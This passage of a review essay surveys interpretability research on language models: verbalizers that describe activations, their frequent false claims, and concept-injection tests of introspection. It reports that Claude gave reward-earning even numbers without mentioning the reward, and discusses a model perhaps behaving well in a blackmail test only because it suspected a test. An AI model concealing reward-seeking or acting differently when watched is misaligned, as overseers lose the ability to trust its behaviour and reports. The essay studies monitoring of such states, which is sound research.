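The descriptions can still be revealing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude had written any of the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations. Claude stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

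The descriptions also contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text that the studied model had been reading. For the four verbalizers that Anthropic had released, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. One passage said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. A verbalizer for the Qwen model correctly described the passage as revealing someone's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

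However, a different model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions evidently carry a lot of information even when most of their sentences are wrong. The error rate also depends partly on how Lek and colleagues measured it, since a claim about what the model is about to write may be true even if nothing in the text so far supports it.

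Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes. They found that general claims were true more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in their study, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

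A sceptic might suspect that a verbalizer just guesses the text around the activation and paraphrases it. Experiments on models that hide a secret word partly answer this doubt. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers stated the hidden word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though they had been trained on the original models and not on the altered copies that hid the word. A verbalizer could still work out "moon" from a hint about tides, so the evidence is most convincing when the model has not yet given any hints. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between each altered model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

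### Identifying a state and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argued that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description picks out the right activation. They imagine a state described as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the reconstruction score.

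They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram of the model's processing suggested that it first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" component with one for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have shown that the proposed explanation was wrong.

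Šekrst and Geld are right about what reconstruction rewards. Their argument is weaker against findings such as the planned rhyme, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the activation and observed the model's behaviour. In a similar test, they asked Claude for a random odd number after a system prompt had revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference in activation at a single token, Claude gave more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but think it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

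Inner states are hardest to confirm where developers most want to detect them, such as when a model may suspect a test without saying so. In a version of the blackmail test that Sofroniew and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Claude behaved well only because it suspected a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

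Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot observe what Claude really believed, so they changed things that should affect the belief. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. Steering Claude towards or away from awareness of being tested also had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that registered only how artificial a prompt looked would have passed the same checks.

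The method flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, which supports their objection because in both the user was discussing how to design tests. It seems to have detected the topic of testing there, not a belief that a test was under way. Researchers could separate the two possibilities with real requests that look contrived and tests that look ordinary, provided they had some independent reason to think that the model could distinguish real requests from tests.

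People came to trust thermometers partly because different thermometers agreed. Oracles and verbalizers, which describe a model's activations in words, do not agree nearly as well. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), when one of each was applied to the same activation, their descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. The descriptions may have covered different aspects of the activation, but then neither confirms the other.

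### Asking the model

Another way to learn about a model's inner state is to ask it. But its training text is full of people describing their feelings, so it can produce such descriptions whatever is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore set four criteria for introspection.

The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, which means that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but may only be repeating what it learned in training. The third criterion, internality, rules out a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must have what Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation, meaning that it registers that it is in the state and does not simply put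 the state into words. If a model is stimulated so that it tends to say "love" and is then asked what it is thinking about, it might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation.

Lindsey tested this by inserting concepts into Claude's activations. To get a pattern for capital letters, for instance, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. When the capitals pattern was added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

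The two best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the most suitable layer and strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says the evidence for the fourth criterion is only indirect.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. So its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. People can be misled in a similar way. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces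 and the researchers secretly swapped them. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

### Success rates and false alarms

Several groups repeated the insertion experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried 821 concepts on two very large models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, inserted a concept during an earlier turn of the conversation and removed it before asking the question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares models at different stages of training. The table gives their results in that order. The rates for the first two models are from each model's best layer and exclude incoherent replies.

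| Model | "Yes" with a concept inserted | "Yes" with nothing inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after an explanation of how introspection might work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |

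A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still produce no false alarms in 30 trials about one time in five. In the last row, the untrained Gemma model's answer was yes in about 40% of trials whether or not anything was there, so its correct answers were not evidence that it had detected anything.

An insertion might also make a model more inclined to say yes. It has little effect on answers to simple factual questions, but Lederman and Mahowald tried stranger ones. At a layer and strength where Qwen did well, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, whether it had received a thought, than to any of these. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as that it had received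 one itself.

The models were much worse at naming the concept, getting at most 14% right. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something unusual has happened but have little access to what it is, and so guess. They compare this with the view of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often make up explanations of their behaviour afterwards.

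Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest, by contrast, that a model can identify an inserted concept. Asked to choose from a list of nine concepts, their model picked "death" correctly 89% of the time and "truth" 86%, though it never picked "cats" or "bread". But an insertion also makes related words more likely, which alone could lead the model to choose the right word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes largely separate mechanisms for detecting an insertion and naming the concept. So the model may well detect an insertion with almost no information about its content. The detection would still be accurate information about the model's own state, just as a person can feel that something is wrong without knowing what.

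### Whether the report depends on the state

To test whether a model's report is grounded in the inner state it describes, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett point out a weakness of this method in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as bold. The training may have separately made the model bold and made it say so, in which case the description would be true but would not depend on the boldness.

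Morris and Plunkett thought Lindsey's experiment avoided this problem for detection, because nothing about capital letters should make a model say that it has received an injection. The problem remains when the model has to name the injected concept, since injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway.

A commenter then showed how detection might fail too. The commenter imagined a playwright who has bet that the word "aardvark" will fit into a play in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright makes the patient say yes so that the next line can mention an aardvark. Similarly, a model steered towards "ocean" might answer yes because that answer allows a mention of the ocean to follow. Morris and Plunkett amended their post to acknowledge this possibility.

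Lindsey responded by changing the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, and got similar results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports similar results for two open models, and also for a prompt that penalised any mention of a concept. If the models had been saying yes only because it let them mention the concept, these changes should have stopped them.

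*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that a model could not pass just by tending to say yes. The researchers inserted a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". Three small models named the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When nothing had been inserted, they wrongly named a place in 11% to 37% of trials. The researchers had also selected the concepts that were easiest to locate.

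They then looked for the parts of each model responsible for these reports. One small group of components affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two others affected which place it reported. Redirecting those one or two components to a different place usually changed the model's answer to match. This is good evidence that the report depends on processing inside the model, although the state was artificial and would never arise in normal use.

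Some researchers think the models only detect anomalies and cannot tell an internal change from unusual input. Zou and colleagues found that typing a concept's name into the text, without inserting the concept into the model, seldom led a model to point to that place. But models that process pictures do confuse the two. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model shown a plain grey image correctly reported an inserted concept as a thought in 35% of trials. When the model had already processed a real photograph, it correctly reported the concept as a thought in less than 3% of trials and said the concept was visible in the picture in about 70% or more. A state inside the model caused these reports, but the model was wrong about where the concept came from.

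### Self-monitoring and introspection

The philosopher Daria Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that even a reliable report of an inner state need not be introspection. A smart heating system monitors its own thermostats, adjusts itself and sends readings to its owner's phone, and nobody thinks it introspects. Zakharova also thinks introspection requires a subject who persists over time, and that only a written record connects the steps of a model's conversation.

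Zakharova's main example is an experiment in which a model estimated its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is, by judging the style of something it had just written. Anyone else could have made the same estimate from the same text, so the model had no special knowledge of itself. This objection does not apply to inserted concepts, which leave the text unchanged. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' result also suggests that a written record is not the only connection between steps. They had removed the concept before they asked about it, and the wording of the conversation was unchanged, but stored activations from the earlier turn still affected the answer.

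This continuity is very limited and may not be enough for a subject to exist. Introspection may not need more, since someone with severe amnesia can presumably still report a headache. The comparison with the heating system is harder to answer, because a more complicated monitor is still a monitor. If introspection means that somebody is aware of the state, none of these experiments can establish it, and Lindsey does not claim that they do.

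### Who teaches the report

Skinner asked how a community can teach people to describe events that it cannot observe. Applying that question to language models is an inference, but it helps explain some of these results. A model learns the vocabulary of inner states from text written by people, who learned it by the methods Skinner described and knew nothing about the model's activations.

Developers then train the model as an assistant, and often train it to deny having thoughts or feelings. Rewarding the denial whatever the activations are trains the model to answer without regard to its own state. This would explain why removing Gemma's tendency to refuse made it much better at detecting insertions. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the activations near the end of their model's processing strongly favoured "yes" after an insertion, but the last few layers weakened the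 signal before it reached the output.

Unlike parents teaching a child, developers can teach a language model to report its inner states accurately, because they know which concept they inserted into the model and when. An experimenter who drugs a pigeon and rewards only the correct signal has the same advantage. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a small trained adjustment that raised detection of concepts not used in training by 75 percentage points, without increasing false alarms.

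Another of its findings fits Skinner's account less well. Models learned to tell whether a thought had been injected when developers trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, on almost any subject. Nobody had rewarded them for reporting injected thoughts. The prompt defines an injected thought, so a model may be following an instruction, which Skinner's followers distinguish from behaviour shaped by reward. But an instruction can only supply the word for a difference the model is already sensitive to, and nobody has yet explained why comparing answers on unrelated subjects should produce that sensitivity.
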